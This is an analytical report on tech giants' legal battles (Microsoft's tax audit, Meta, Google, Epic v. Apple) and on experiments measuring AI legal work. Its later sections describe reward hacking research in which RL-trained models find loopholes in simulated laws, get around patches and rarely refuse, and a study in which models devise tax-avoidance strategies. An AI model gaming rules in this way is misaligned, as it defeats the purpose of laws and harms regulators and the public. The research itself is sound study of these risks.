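Microsoft's dispute with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is about transfer pricing, the prices that parts of one company charge each other. Suppose an American parent owns software rights that will earn $100 million and sells them for $40 million to a subsidiary that pays 2% tax. The other $60 million is then taxed at 2% instead of the American rate, which was 35% at the time, and the group saves about $20 million. The law requires the parent to charge the price that two independent companies would have agreed on. But nobody else buys such rights, so each side needs economists to argue about what that price would have been.

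The IRS began auditing Microsoft's taxes for 2004 to 2006 in 2007. It settled part of the case in 2011 but reopened the audit in 2012, where Fortune's (2023) account begins. In 2014 it took the unusual step of hiring Quinn Emanuel, a large litigation firm, on an initial contract of about $2.2 million. A temporary regulation let such contractors question witnesses. The IRS later put the disputed tax at $28.9 billion. If the lawyers raised the agency's chance of collecting that by one percentage point, their work would be worth $289 million, about 130 times the initial contract.

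Microsoft objected that a private law firm, Quinn Emanuel, was doing the government's work, and it resisted demands for documents and testimony. In November 2015 Judge Ricardo Martinez ordered Microsoft to comply, though the extent of the firm's involvement troubled him. The two sides then argued over which documents Microsoft could withhold as privileged, and Martinez did not order it to hand over most of the disputed documents until January 2020.

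By then Congress had passed the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, which allows only government employees to question witnesses under oath in a tax audit. The act also lets the IRS show outsiders the documents it has demanded only if they are giving expert help. ProPublica reported in 2020 that Microsoft's allies had lobbied for these restrictions. The agency can still hire economists, but it can't hire a team of trial lawyers to run the questioning. It is unclear whether an AI company that sorted the documents would count as giving expert help.

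The IRS finally proposed its adjustments in September 2023, seeking $28.9 billion for 2004 to 2013, plus penalties and interest. Microsoft says in *An update on our IRS tax audit* that this was the first time the agency had explained its views in detail, and that the company has since changed the practices in question. Microsoft is appealing within the IRS before going to court. Microsoft (2026) reported no change in the amount as of March 31, 2026, and the IRS was still auditing 2014 to 2017.

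The claim equals 18% of the roughly $160 billion in profit that Microsoft earned over the ten years the claim covers. This is a fairer comparison than with fiscal 2023 alone, when the claim equals about 14% of Microsoft's revenue and 40% of its profit.

Delay helps Microsoft less than it would help a firm facing a fixed fine, because the IRS charges interest. At an assumed average of 4% a year, a tax bill due in 2009 would have nearly doubled by 2026. Microsoft still gains from waiting if it can earn more on the money than the IRS charges in interest, or if witnesses forget what happened. No court has decided whether Microsoft owes the tax, so the IRS has not yet lost. But a tax system is not working well if it takes 19 years to get this far on one company's bill.

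### Facebook's privacy order and the case against Meta

In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then making it public. The case ended in a 2012 consent order that carried no fine, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Facebook had to stop misleading people about privacy, set up a privacy programme and pay for an outside assessment every two years for 20 years.

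The assessments did not work. In 2017 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers reported that Facebook's privacy controls were effective, although Facebook had known since 2015 that an app had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Newspapers exposed this in March 2018. The government then accused Facebook of breaching the order, partly by misleading users about how much data their friends' apps could collect.

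Facebook settled with the FTC in July 2019 for $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit. The FTC could hardly have won that much without the earlier order. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal, partly because it protected Facebook's executives from liability.

Meta and the FTC dispute whether the company has kept to the new terms, which a court approved in 2020. In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply fully and proposed to bar it from making money from minors' data. Meta challenged the agency's power to change the settlement. In November 2026, three and a half years after the accusation, Meta's lawyer was still telling a judge that the court has exclusive authority over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

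The FTC's antitrust case against Meta, then called Facebook, went worse. The company bought Instagram in 2012, after the FTC reviewed the deal and allowed it, and WhatsApp in 2014. In December 2020 the FTC sued to undo both purchases, arguing that they protected a monopoly in "personal social networking". Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025, after a six-week trial.

The FTC lost its case against Meta largely because of timing. Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) explains that the agency sued under a law that lets it stop only conduct that "currently violates the law or imminently will". The FTC therefore had to prove that Meta was a monopolist in 2025, and showing that it had power in 2012 or 2014 was not enough. Boasberg wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* that the market had "changed markedly" in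 the five years since the FTC sued, and he found that Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube.

MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports that Meta says in its appeal brief that friends' posts make up under 15% of what people see in Facebook's news feed and 5% on Instagram. Those figures deserve some suspicion, since Meta chooses what its feeds show. TikTok's popularity is harder for the FTC to explain away, because Meta did not create it. The agency was still pressing its appeal in October 2026.

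The FTC lost on the merits, not because Meta hid evidence or exhausted the agency. Boasberg had warned the FTC in 2022 and again in 2024 that its claims might be hard to prove, according to JD Supra's *Federal Court Doesn't “Like” FTC Claim That Meta Is a Monopolist*. The FTC might have had a stronger case in 2014, but it waited eight years after the Instagram deal to sue, a delay that Meta's lawyers did not cause.

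### Google search

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020 over the contracts that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers. Google spent $26.3 billion on such deals in 2021. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that it had broken the law. Mehta (2025) recalled in *United States v. Google LLC* that the agreements had locked up the most efficient ways to reach people who search for more than a decade. The government's win on the merits is evidence that even one of the richest companies in the world can lose in court.

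The government then got much less than it asked for. In September 2025 Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, rejected a conditional sale of the Android operating system, and banned exclusive contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). Google may still pay to be the default search engine, but it must share some search data with qualified competitors, overseen by a technical committee. The final judgment followed on December 5, 2025. It lasts six years and includes no fine.

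Generative AI barely figured in the case against Google when it began. By the remedies stage, investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into products that might replace ordinary search, and Judge Mehta wrote that this had "changed the course of this case". If new rivals could already threaten Google, there was less reason to break it up, and he thought a judge should be humble about predicting such a market. AI softened the order but also widened it, extending the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's Gemini app. Otherwise Google might have used such contracts to shut rivals out of the new market, as it had in search.

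Mehta said he would reconsider a ban on payments if competition did not recover, but the states don't want to wait. They have told the appeals court that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports. Google is appealing against the monopoly ruling itself. The two sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, more than six years after the lawsuit began.

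Google and the government are also fighting over supervision. In a September 2025 brief, Google (2025) called the government's demand for unlimited compliance reports, interviews and documents unreasonable. In October 2026 it complained to the trial court that enforcers were demanding measures beyond the remedies order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. It is too early to say whether search has become more competitive, because the judgment is only a year old.

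Google had also destroyed possible evidence. Its internal chat system deleted many messages after a day by default. When the lawsuit began, Google should have kept any chats that might be relevant, but it left employees to decide which ones to save and did not turn off automatic deletion until February 2023. It also trained staff to copy lawyers into sensitive emails, which made it easier to claim legal privilege.

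In his 2024 ruling Mehta criticised all this but imposed no sanction, since the government had won the main points. He warned that Google "may not be so lucky in the next one". In Epic's separate case against Google, a California judge had already let the jury assume that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case. The jury found for Epic in December 2023.

Mehta's leniency makes sense within that case, but it gives firms an incentive to delete evidence. A company that deletes damaging messages may win because they are gone. If it loses anyway, a judge may decide the deletion made no difference and decline to punish it.

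A second judge has since refused to break Google up. Leonie Brinkema had found that it illegally monopolised parts of the market for advertising technology, but in September 2026 she ordered changes in its conduct instead of a sale. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, argues that neither remedy matches the offence. Vaheesan's employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs for the government in both cases. The criticism is reasonable, but it is about judges' caution, which Google's resources only partly explain.

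### Epic Games v. Apple

Apple takes a commission of up to 30% on digital goods sold in iPhone apps. It also used to forbid apps from telling users that they could pay less elsewhere. Epic, which makes the game Fortnite, deliberately broke its contract with Apple in 2020 and sued. It lost most of the case. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected its federal antitrust claims, but in September 2021 she found that the ban on telling users about cheaper options broke California's unfair competition law. Her injunction barred Apple from prohibiting "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that led to other ways of paying.

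Appeals kept the injunction on hold until January 2024. Apple used part of that time to work out how to comply without losing money. Rulings reprinted in Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) describe two plans its staff studied in 2023. Under the first, Apple would charge nothing on purchases made through outside links but would tightly restrict the links' appearance and placement. Under the second, it would drop most of the restrictions and charge 27%. Apple chose to combine the 27% charge with the first plan's restrictions.

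No sensible developer would accept Apple's terms for purchases made through a link. If a player buys a $10 Fortnite costume through Apple, the developer keeps $7.00. If the player follows a link to buy it elsewhere, Apple takes $2.70 and the developer must also pay someone to process the payment. If processing costs 5%, the developer keeps $6.80, and some players give up before completing the purchase. Apple knew that processing would cost developers more than the 3% of the price it had taken off its commission.

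Apple had made similar calculations about those lost buyers. With no commission, the developer in this example would keep $9.50 per sale, so links would be worth using unless more than 26% of buyers gave up before paying. Apple therefore had a reason to make the links awkward even if it charged nothing. It required a full-page warning, and employees discussed how to make the wording "scarier". It also allowed "buttons" only if they had no visible shape, so that they looked like plain text.

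Epic went back to court in March 2024. After six days of hearings, Gonzalez Rogers suspected that Apple had made up its explanations for use in the litigation, and she ordered it to produce all its documents about the decision. Apple claimed that many were privileged, but it withdrew or lost most of those claims. The documents contradicted Apple's witnesses. For example, Apple had said it based the commission on a consultants' report, but the report dated from January 2024 and Apple had apparently picked the rate in July 2023.

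On April 30, 2025, the judge held Apple in civil contempt for disobeying a court order. She found that a vice-president had lied under oath and that the chief executive, Tim Cook, had ignored a colleague who wanted to comply. She immediately banned all commissions on linked purchases and asked federal prosecutors to consider criminal contempt charges. Apple changed its American rules within days, and Fortnite returned to American iPhones in May.

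The appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but thought a permanent ban on commissions went too far, because it punished Apple instead of making it comply. It told Gonzalez Rogers to work out what Apple could fairly charge. On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear Apple's appeal on the single question of whether a court can hold a company in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an order that does not mention the conduct.

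Apple has a serious argument, because the injunction did not mention commissions and a company should know in advance what it can be punished for. Several appeals courts are stricter than the one in California about when a party can be held in contempt. In one case, after a judge blocked a government ban on offshore drilling, the Interior Department promptly issued a very similar one. An appeals court held that this was not contempt because the judge's order had not forbidden a new ban.

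Epic replies that Apple's approach would mean "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole", according to Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*. *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026) reports that 32 states, the District of Columbia, Spotify and Microsoft support Epic. Even if Apple wins, part of the contempt finding might survive, because the appeals court held that the invisible buttons and a limit on wording violated the injunction's literal terms.

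### Time, money and conduct

| Dispute | Time from start to remedy | Payment compared with the firm's income | Did conduct change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's taxes | No final bill 19 years after the audit began | $28.9 billion claimed, or 14% of revenue and 40% of profit in fiscal 2023 | Microsoft says so |
| Facebook's privacy order | 7 years from the order to the penalty | $5 billion, or 9% of revenue and 23% of profit in 2018 | New duties, but the FTC says Meta has not fully complied |
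| Meta's acquisitions | No remedy; Meta won after 5 years | Nothing | No |
| Google search | 5 years from lawsuit to final judgment | No fine | Exclusive contracts banned, payments for defaults allowed |
| Epic v. Apple | 1 year to the injunction, nearly 5 to compliance | No fine | Yes, after the contempt order |

The two largest cases about market power ended without a fine because the government had asked the courts to change the firms' conduct. Private parties can still sue for damages, but unless they do, Google keeps whatever it earned from its illegal contracts. Apple keeps the commissions it collected while it ignored the injunction. In Becker's terms, a firm that expects this outcome has little to lose by breaking the law until a judge forces it to stop.

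### Is delay a failure of enforcement?

The cases against Meta and Google support the view that delay makes the law ineffective when markets change quickly. In both, new competitors appeared during the litigation, and the judge gave them great weight. The Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* concludes from the same events that the lawsuit was perhaps less necessary than it seemed, because competition emerged before the judge ruled.

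The arrival of AI competitors is comforting only if they would have done as well without Google's violation. By Judge Mehta's account, Google's contracts had kept rivals from growing for over a decade before then. The later change in the market did not compensate people who had used a worse search engine or paid more for advertising in those years. Google could also use its search profits to build its own AI products.

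The number of years is a crude measure of failure, however. The authorities caused some of the delay in these cases, as when the FTC took no action over Instagram for eight years, and some was needed for a fair trial. A better measure is the share of the benefit from breaking the law that the firm has received by the time it has to stop. Suppose a practice would earn steady profits for six years and then none. A ban after five years removes only a sixth of the benefit, and a ban after seven removes none. A fine or tax bill that grows with interest keeps its value despite delay, so 19 years of delay may hurt the IRS less than five years hurt the Justice Department.

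The Apple case is the best evidence that courts can still bind the largest firms. Gonzalez Rogers made Apple produce its internal documents, read what its staff had written at the time, and threatened consequences that the company could not treat as a business expense. She did not need to understand Apple's technology better than Apple did to do this. Courts can also act fast when they have to. In August 2020, less than two weeks after Epic sued, she temporarily stopped Apple from cutting off Epic's tools for other developers.

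But getting that far took a determined opponent. Epic had the money to keep going back to court, understood the app business and stood to earn more if it won. An agency with other cases to run might have settled in 2024. If a frontier AI developer broke a promise about safety testing, its rivals might have no similar reason to sue, and might even prefer little scrutiny.

These disputes give only limited support to the idea that rich firms defeat the law by outmatching their opponents. The government beat Google, a rival beat Apple on an important point, and Meta won its antitrust case on the facts. The capacity gap was clearest in the Microsoft audit, where the IRS tried to hire better lawyers and Congress stopped it. In the other cases, the authorities struggled most to get a remedy soon enough to matter. Four famous cases also can't show how often a firm's lawyers deter an agency from suing.

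### How AI could change such cases

AI might lengthen lawsuits even if both sides have it, because a judge must read everything they file. The simple contest model, in which equal gains in productivity cancel out, leaves out the judge. Suppose a judge can decide ten disputed motions a month and the parties file eight. If AI lets them file 12, the backlog grows by two a month, and after five years it amounts to a year's work. Judges may be able to prevent this by limiting filings or using AI themselves, but a firm that profits from delay has no reason to help them.

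Delay would do more harm in AI cases because the products change so fast. A developer may replace a model within months, so a five-year lawsuit would probably end long after the model was gone. Under the rule that defeated the FTC's case against Meta, the agency would have to show that the developer was still breaking the law or was about to. Prosecutors and agencies seeking penalties for past conduct do not have to show this.

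If firms plan with AI and do not keep the records, judges will have less evidence of what the firms intended. Such evidence is easy to lose. Google lost some of its chats just by leaving a default setting unchanged.

The Supreme Court's decision in Apple's case could matter more than the rest of this history. Apple's finance staff spent months finding a way to obey the wording of an injunction while keeping the revenue the order was meant to threaten. An AI system could search an order for loopholes in an afternoon and estimate what each was worth. If judges can punish only what they have expressly forbidden, they will have to close loopholes one at a time, after the firm has used them.

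## Experiments on AI doing legal work and finding loopholes

Apple's staff spent months finding a way around the purpose of a court order. Researchers have begun to measure how much of that kind of work AI can do. Some experiments time and grade people doing legal tasks with and without AI, and others have AI models look for loopholes by themselves. None of them set a large firm against its regulator, so they give only a partial answer.

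### Trials with law students

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI help with legal analysis. Sixty students at the University of Minnesota each drafted a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a memo to a client, with or without GPT-4. The researchers graded the work without knowing who had used AI. Students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and unevenly. The weakest students gained the most in quality, while fast and slow students saved about the same amount of time.

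Later tools improved quality as well. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared students without AI to students using either OpenAI's o1-preview or Vincent AI. o1-preview is an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. Vincent AI looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. The trial involved 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. Both tools raised the quality of the work, and productivity rose significantly in five of the six tasks, by between 50% and 130%. The working-paper version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* gave a wider range, from 34% to 140%. It also found that o1-preview led students to include some invented material, while students with Vincent AI did so about as often as students without AI.

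These gains are about as large as the two-thirds gain that made the breach profitable in the contest model. But the trial did not test whether better work wins cases, and a regulator could also have used either tool.

In a 2026 trial at Minnesota, about 100 second- and third-year students worked on an unfamiliar legal topic. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a post by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes its four steps:

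1. Students had up to 75 minutes to turn five sources into a summary of the law. Half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. Everyone took a short test of what they had understood, without AI or the sources.
3. Everyone had an hour to apply the law to a client's problem, again without AI.
4. Everyone had 20 minutes to revise that second memo with Gemini.

The students who used AI in the first step wrote summaries that were 50% to 70% better, and finished sooner, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They also did better in the third step, when nobody had AI, probably because their own summaries gave them a better starting point. In the last step, AI improved many of the weak memos but made some of the strong ones worse.

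In this trial and the GPT-4 one, AI helped weaker writers more than stronger ones. If the same is true of professionals, giving everyone the same assistant would help an agency with junior staff more than a company with elite lawyers, and the capacity gap would shrink. But each student in the trials had only one assistant and about an hour per task. When a company runs hundreds of AI agents on a case for months, the main limits are its budget and how much of their output its lawyers can check, so the richer side would have the advantage.

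### How well current models do

All of these trials used models that are now old. The best evidence for late 2026 comes from a test written by Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes its 120 private tasks, which come from 24 areas of practice, including mergers, tax and litigation. An AI agent gets a folder of documents and must produce a finished piece of legal work. Two AI judges check the work against a list of yes-or-no criteria, and the agent passes a task only if the work meets every one.

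Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which ran the test in November. It met 96% of the individual criteria but passed only 27% of the tasks. The pass rate can be this much lower because small failures add up. If a task had 35 criteria and a model met each one independently 96.3% of the time, it would meet all 35 only about 27% of the time.

The leaderboard includes no human lawyers, so it is hard to say how a 27% pass rate compares with what a good junior associate would achieve. A lawyer could usually fix the few things the model got wrong, but would have to check the whole document to find them. Large companies and agencies both have people to do this checking, but agencies have fewer.

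An agency could afford AI this good. Meta's Muse Ember passed 25% of the tasks and cost about 12 cents per task, compared with $10.55 for Gemini 4 Argon. General ability is a poor predictor of these scores. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, passed only 5%.

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that the best score on Harvey's test rose from about 7% in May 2026 to 25% in October, though different organisations ran the two evaluations. It also describes a harder test of long legal matters, on which no model met every criterion for even one matter. Zhang, Esposito and Yang work for micro1, which made the harder test.

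So far AI does not seem to have led companies to take much legal work away from outside law firms. Zhang and colleagues found that 29.0% of privately employed lawyers worked outside the legal industry in 2024, compared with 28.7% in 2019. The 2024 figure is too old to reflect the AI agents of 2026, and these percentages would not reflect any extra work that legal departments did without hiring more lawyers.

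### People who sue without lawyers

Outside the laboratory, the clearest change is among people without lawyers. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) studied about 2.8 million civil cases filed in American federal courts from 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.3% of the cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They brought 16.9% afterwards, and 22.3% in the last quarter of the data.

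Zhang and colleagues compared this rise with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 districts, since prisoners presumably have less access to chatbots. By 2025, self-representation had risen 6.6 percentage points more among non-prisoners than among prisoners, or 5.7 after adjusting for earlier trends. In California's small claims courts, where a plaintiff only has to fill in a one-page form, filings did not rise. These results are consistent with AI having caused the rise by making documents easier to draft, but they do not prove it.

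Cohen-Sasson could not see who had used AI, so he looked for signs of it in the complaints: sentences of even length, a varied vocabulary, and words that AI models overuse. Some people wrote like that before ChatGPT existed, but the share of complaints with strong signs of AI later rose by 13.9 percentage points among those that people wrote freely instead of on a court form.

The flagged complaints cited more law but did worse. Judges dismissed 61% of them, compared with 54% of the others, and the flagged cases tended to end earlier. Cohen-Sasson found no statistically significant difference in win rates, but very few of these cases reach a judgment for either side. AI may have added citations without adding the facts that a claim needs, or it may have encouraged people with weak claims to sue. The comparison covers only finished cases, and many of the recent ones are still open.

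Cohen-Sasson argues that litigants can adopt AI faster than courts can, because courts have to worry about procurement, ethics and reliability. That seems likely, but the study did not measure how fast courts adopt AI. Courts also have not been flooded with cases yet. People without lawyers filed about 9,000 more cases a year than before, but total filings rose by only 3%.

Unlike these plaintiffs, a large company has lawyers who can throw out bad arguments before a judge sees them, so the dismissals are weak evidence of how well a company's filings would do. The study is more relevant to delay, since even a hopeless complaint takes up some of a court's time.

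### Finding new tax strategies

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, 2025) collected 36 known US schemes for reducing tax, most of them from the IRS's public list of transactions it considers abusive. The public descriptions leave out the details, so tax experts spent at least nine hours on each scheme working out its steps and why it arguably met the law's wording.

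The researchers then gave two models the taxpayer's situation, the goal and the relevant law, and asked for a strategy. A tax expert graded the answers from 0 to 3. The top grade meant that the strategy worked under the law provided and made basic commercial sense, even if it differed from the known scheme. OpenAI's o1-preview got the top grade on 11 of the 36 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 on 7.

One of o1-preview's 11 successful strategies appears to be new. It combined existing legal components in an unexpected way. The researchers didn't find it in the court decisions and IRS documents they searched, but they can't rule out that a private adviser thought of it first. No court has considered the strategy, and the expert judged it against selected extracts of tax law, so it could fail under a doctrine the extracts left out.

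The models were much worse at recognising a bad plan. For each known scheme, the researchers changed one step so that it clearly failed, then asked newer models if it was still "viable", meaning that the taxpayer could at least make a reasonable argument for it. An expert would have rejected all 36 broken schemes, but OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20. All three models rejected every scheme when asked the stricter question of whether it was legally correct, but only because the researchers had kept rewriting the broken steps until the models rejected them all.

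At the time of this study, expert checking was the bottleneck. If 11 of 36 plans work and the model cannot identify which ones, someone has to pay a tax lawyer to read all 36. At two hours per plan and $1,000 an hour, that costs $72,000, or about $6,500 for each plan that works. A company with hundreds of millions of dollars of tax at stake could easily afford this. The IRS could afford it too, and Blair-Stanek and colleagues have given the agency all 36 plans while publishing only five.

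A tax strategy can also save a taxpayer money even if it is legally wrong. Under American law, a taxpayer who discloses a strategy and has a reasonable basis for it may escape penalties even if it later fails in court. The taxpayer then owes at most the tax plus interest, and keeps the money if nobody audits the return. An AI system that produces plausible but wrong strategies could therefore cost the state a lot of revenue.

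### SocioHack

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on loopholes, reported in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, without asking the models to find any. They used reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries things, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Models trained this way often find ways to score highly without doing what the designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Liu and colleagues tested whether this would also happen when the score depended on a law.

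SocioHack is a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 are based on real rules in which people once found loopholes, such as those on insider trading, drug patents and airline tickets, with the amendments that closed the loopholes removed. An AI model wrote another 20 around planted loopholes, and the last 20 are versions of those 20 set in invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

The model under training was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each round of training went as follows:

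1. The model read the rules, its role and how it would earn points. In the airline system, for example, a traveller earned points for arriving and for every dollar saved.
2. It wrote six plans in ordinary language.
3. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, worked out which actions each plan involved and what would follow from them, and calculated the points. The model under training could not see how this simulator worked.
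4. Plans that broke a rule added in an earlier round got no reward. The others got a reward based on their rank within the group, plus a larger bonus if they beat the best score so far.
5. Training made the model more likely to write plans like those with above-average rewards.
6. Gemini turned each successful loophole into a new rule, called a patch, which closed it for the next round.

Suppose one of six plans breaks a patch and the other five rank evenly from 0 to 1. The top plan also sets a new record, so its reward is 1 for its rank plus a bonus of 1. The other four valid plans get a bonus of 0.5, which brings their totals to between 0.5 and 1.25. The average for all six is about 0.9, so training pushes the model strongly towards the record-breaking plan and away from the forbidden one, even though the prompt never mentions loopholes.

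After ten rounds, Liu and colleagues checked how many of the removed amendments the model's plans would have made necessary. They compared the result with those of three methods that used the same model without training it, each limited to the same number of plans. In the first, the model wrote all its plans at once, without seeing any patches. In the second, it wrote them in rounds and saw the patches. The third produced new plans by combining and altering the best earlier ones.

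| Method | Real loopholes found | Planted loopholes found | Planted loopholes found in invented worlds | Plans on real rules that matched a known loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All plans at once | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% | 84.34% |
| Rounds with patches | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% | 79.32% |
| Breeding plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% | 78.73% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% | 90.85% |

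The trained model did best on the real rules, rediscovering 61% of the loopholes, and about nine in ten of its plans matched a loophole that someone later closed. But the untrained model found 54% just by writing plans to earn as many points as possible. The model had most of the ability before training, and training gave no clear advantage on the planted loopholes.

An AI judge, also Gemini 3 Flash, decided whether a plan matched a loophole. To check the judge, two people independently labelled 100 pairs of plans and amendments. They agreed on 83, and a third person settled the rest. The judge's label matched the final human label on 93 pairs. In three of the other seven, it counted a plan as a match when the plan only did what the amendment required, and in four it missed a real match.

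### Why patching did not end the search

Liu and colleagues continued the training for 100 rounds on five of the real rule systems. The model kept finding new loopholes to the end, including 65 in the airline rules and 64 in the drug patent rules. Many patches addressed the visible trick but not the mechanism behind it, so the model could obey the new wording and carry on much as before.

Suppose a state funds schools by their graduation rates, and schools respond by expelling weak students before the final exams. A patch that bans those expulsions leaves the incentive in place, and a school can still persuade the same students to leave. A better patch would count everyone who enrolled when calculating the graduation rate.

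Patching still had some effect. Most of the systems reached their highest scores early, which suggests that the later loopholes were worth less. In the last round, the pass rate was zero in four of the five systems. Each round had only a few plans, so the sample is small, but the result suggests that the patches had made valid, profitable plans hard to find.

Heavier penalties helped less. Making every penalty in the scoring 20 times larger delayed the model's first loophole but hardly changed how many it found in the end. Becker's condition predicts this for loopholes, because a plan that breaks no rule isn't penalized, however large the penalties are.

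The model's own safeguards did little either. It often refused when the researchers directly asked it to hack a system, but almost never when they asked it to maximise a score. When later asked to review the loopholes it had found, it identified only 37% of them as exploitative. A manager who asks an AI system for the cheapest plan that complies with the rules might therefore receive one that defeats the rules' purpose, and no message would show that anyone had intended this. Investigators rely heavily on messages that show intent, as they did in the Volkswagen and Apple cases.

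### From the simulator to a real firm

SocioHack shows that a small model can find known kinds of loophole cheaply. Whether a company could profit from them is much less certain.

The experiment never tested the plans on real officials, judges or business partners. The same Gemini model interpreted the plans, scored them, wrote the patches and judged the matches, so any blind spot it had would affect the whole experiment. Human reviewers accepted about 90% of a sample of its interpretations. Liu and colleagues asked the untrained model to guess which of two plans the simulator would rate higher, and it was right only 54% of the time. They take this as evidence that the plans exploited the rules rather than the simulator's quirks. The evidence is fairly weak, because training can teach a model to exploit those quirks even if it couldn't have predicted the ratings beforehand.

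Matching an amendment is also easier than writing a workable plan. One short plan for buying cheap airline tickets matched nine of the ten amendments in its system because it combined many well-known tricks. The people who checked the judge decided only whether a plan and an amendment concerned the same loophole, and nobody assessed whether a court would have allowed the plan.

The model may also have read about the loopholes before, since news reports and policy documents had described all the real ones. In the drug patent system, it found loopholes in the order in which American law had dealt with them in 2003 and 2013, and then found some that Congress has only proposed to close. Those proposals were also public, so finding these loopholes is not clear evidence of foresight.

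Memory doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the untrained model found 61% of the loopholes in the invented worlds, more than in the real rules. But an AI model wrote those worlds around planted loopholes, which may have been easier to find. A cleaner test would use laws passed after the model's training ended and compare the loopholes it found with those companies later used.

Whether a model is only recalling known loopholes matters less for an ordinary company that can't afford a specialist, because even a model that repeats them would help it. The largest firms already pay people who know these loopholes, so AI adds to their advantage only if it finds new ones or finds loopholes much faster. On the real rules, 13% of the trained model's distinct plans matched no known amendment. An AI judge rated the plans for feasibility, but no lawyer did, so some of these may be new loopholes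 and others may be bad ideas. The tax study's single new strategy is better evidence that AI can find new loopholes, because an expert checked it.

These experiments may understate what a large firm could do now. Liu and colleagues repeated the training on four other open models, the smallest with 4 billion parameters, and each found between 46% and 52% of the real loopholes. They did not test the leading closed models. The tax study's new strategy came from a model released in 2024. A frontier AI developer in late 2026 has far stronger systems, lawyers to check the results, and private knowledge of its own business.

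### Rules and standards

Liu and colleagues' simulated regulator could respond to a loophole only by adding another rule. Real legal systems can also use standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour, fixes in advance what is forbidden. A standard, such as a duty to drive safely, states a purpose or test that a judge or agency applies afterwards.

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow explained the choice between the two mainly by their costs. Rules cost more to write than standards, because the lawmaker has to think through the cases in advance, but they cost less to apply, because no one has to work out what a standard means in each case. Rules therefore suit conduct that happens often, and standards suit conduct that is rare or varied.

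Suppose a rule costs €10 million to write and each dispute under it costs €10,000 to decide, while a standard costs €1 million to write and each dispute costs €100,000. The rule is cheaper if there are more than 100 disputes. If AI cuts the cost of writing the rule to €4 million, the rule is cheaper with more than 33. But if firms with AI keep finding loopholes and the state has to write five versions, writing them costs €20 million, and the rule is cheaper only with more than 211 disputes. AI could therefore make either rules or standards the cheaper choice.

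The US government took a year or more to close each loophole in its limits on chip exports, which shows how slowly a state can fix a rule even when firms aren't using AI to get around it. In October 2022 the government restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded certain technical thresholds. The chipmaker Nvidia designed versions that stayed below one of those thresholds. The government tightened the limits a year later, Nvidia designed another chip, and in 2025 the government required a licence for that one too.

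A standard can cover a loophole that nobody foresaw. Many countries' general anti-avoidance rules, which are really standards, let tax authorities or courts cancel the benefit of an arrangement that follows the wording of the law but exists mainly to avoid tax. American courts have long looked at the substance of a transaction as well as its form. In SocioHack, by contrast, a plan that used a loophole kept its points, and the patch affected only later plans.

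But cancelling the benefit is not enough to deter anyone. Suppose a loophole is worth €200 million and a court would strike it down 60% of the time. If the firm only has to give back the €200 million when it loses, it should always try, since failing costs it only its legal fees. If it also has to pay a €200 million penalty, it has a 40% chance of gaining €200 million and a 60% chance of losing €200 million. It would lose €40 million on average, so it should leave the loophole alone. But courts are reluctant to punish people for something that no rule clearly forbade, which is the issue in Apple's pending Supreme Court case.

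### Who gains more from finding loopholes

The same AI that finds a loophole for a firm could find it for the people drafting the law. The state also has some advantages over firms. It can test a draft in private for months before any firm sees it. It can leave firms less room to find loopholes, for instance by forbidding an activity without a licence. It also decides which court or agency hears disputes and under what procedure, and it might be able to demand access to the strongest models before companies get them.

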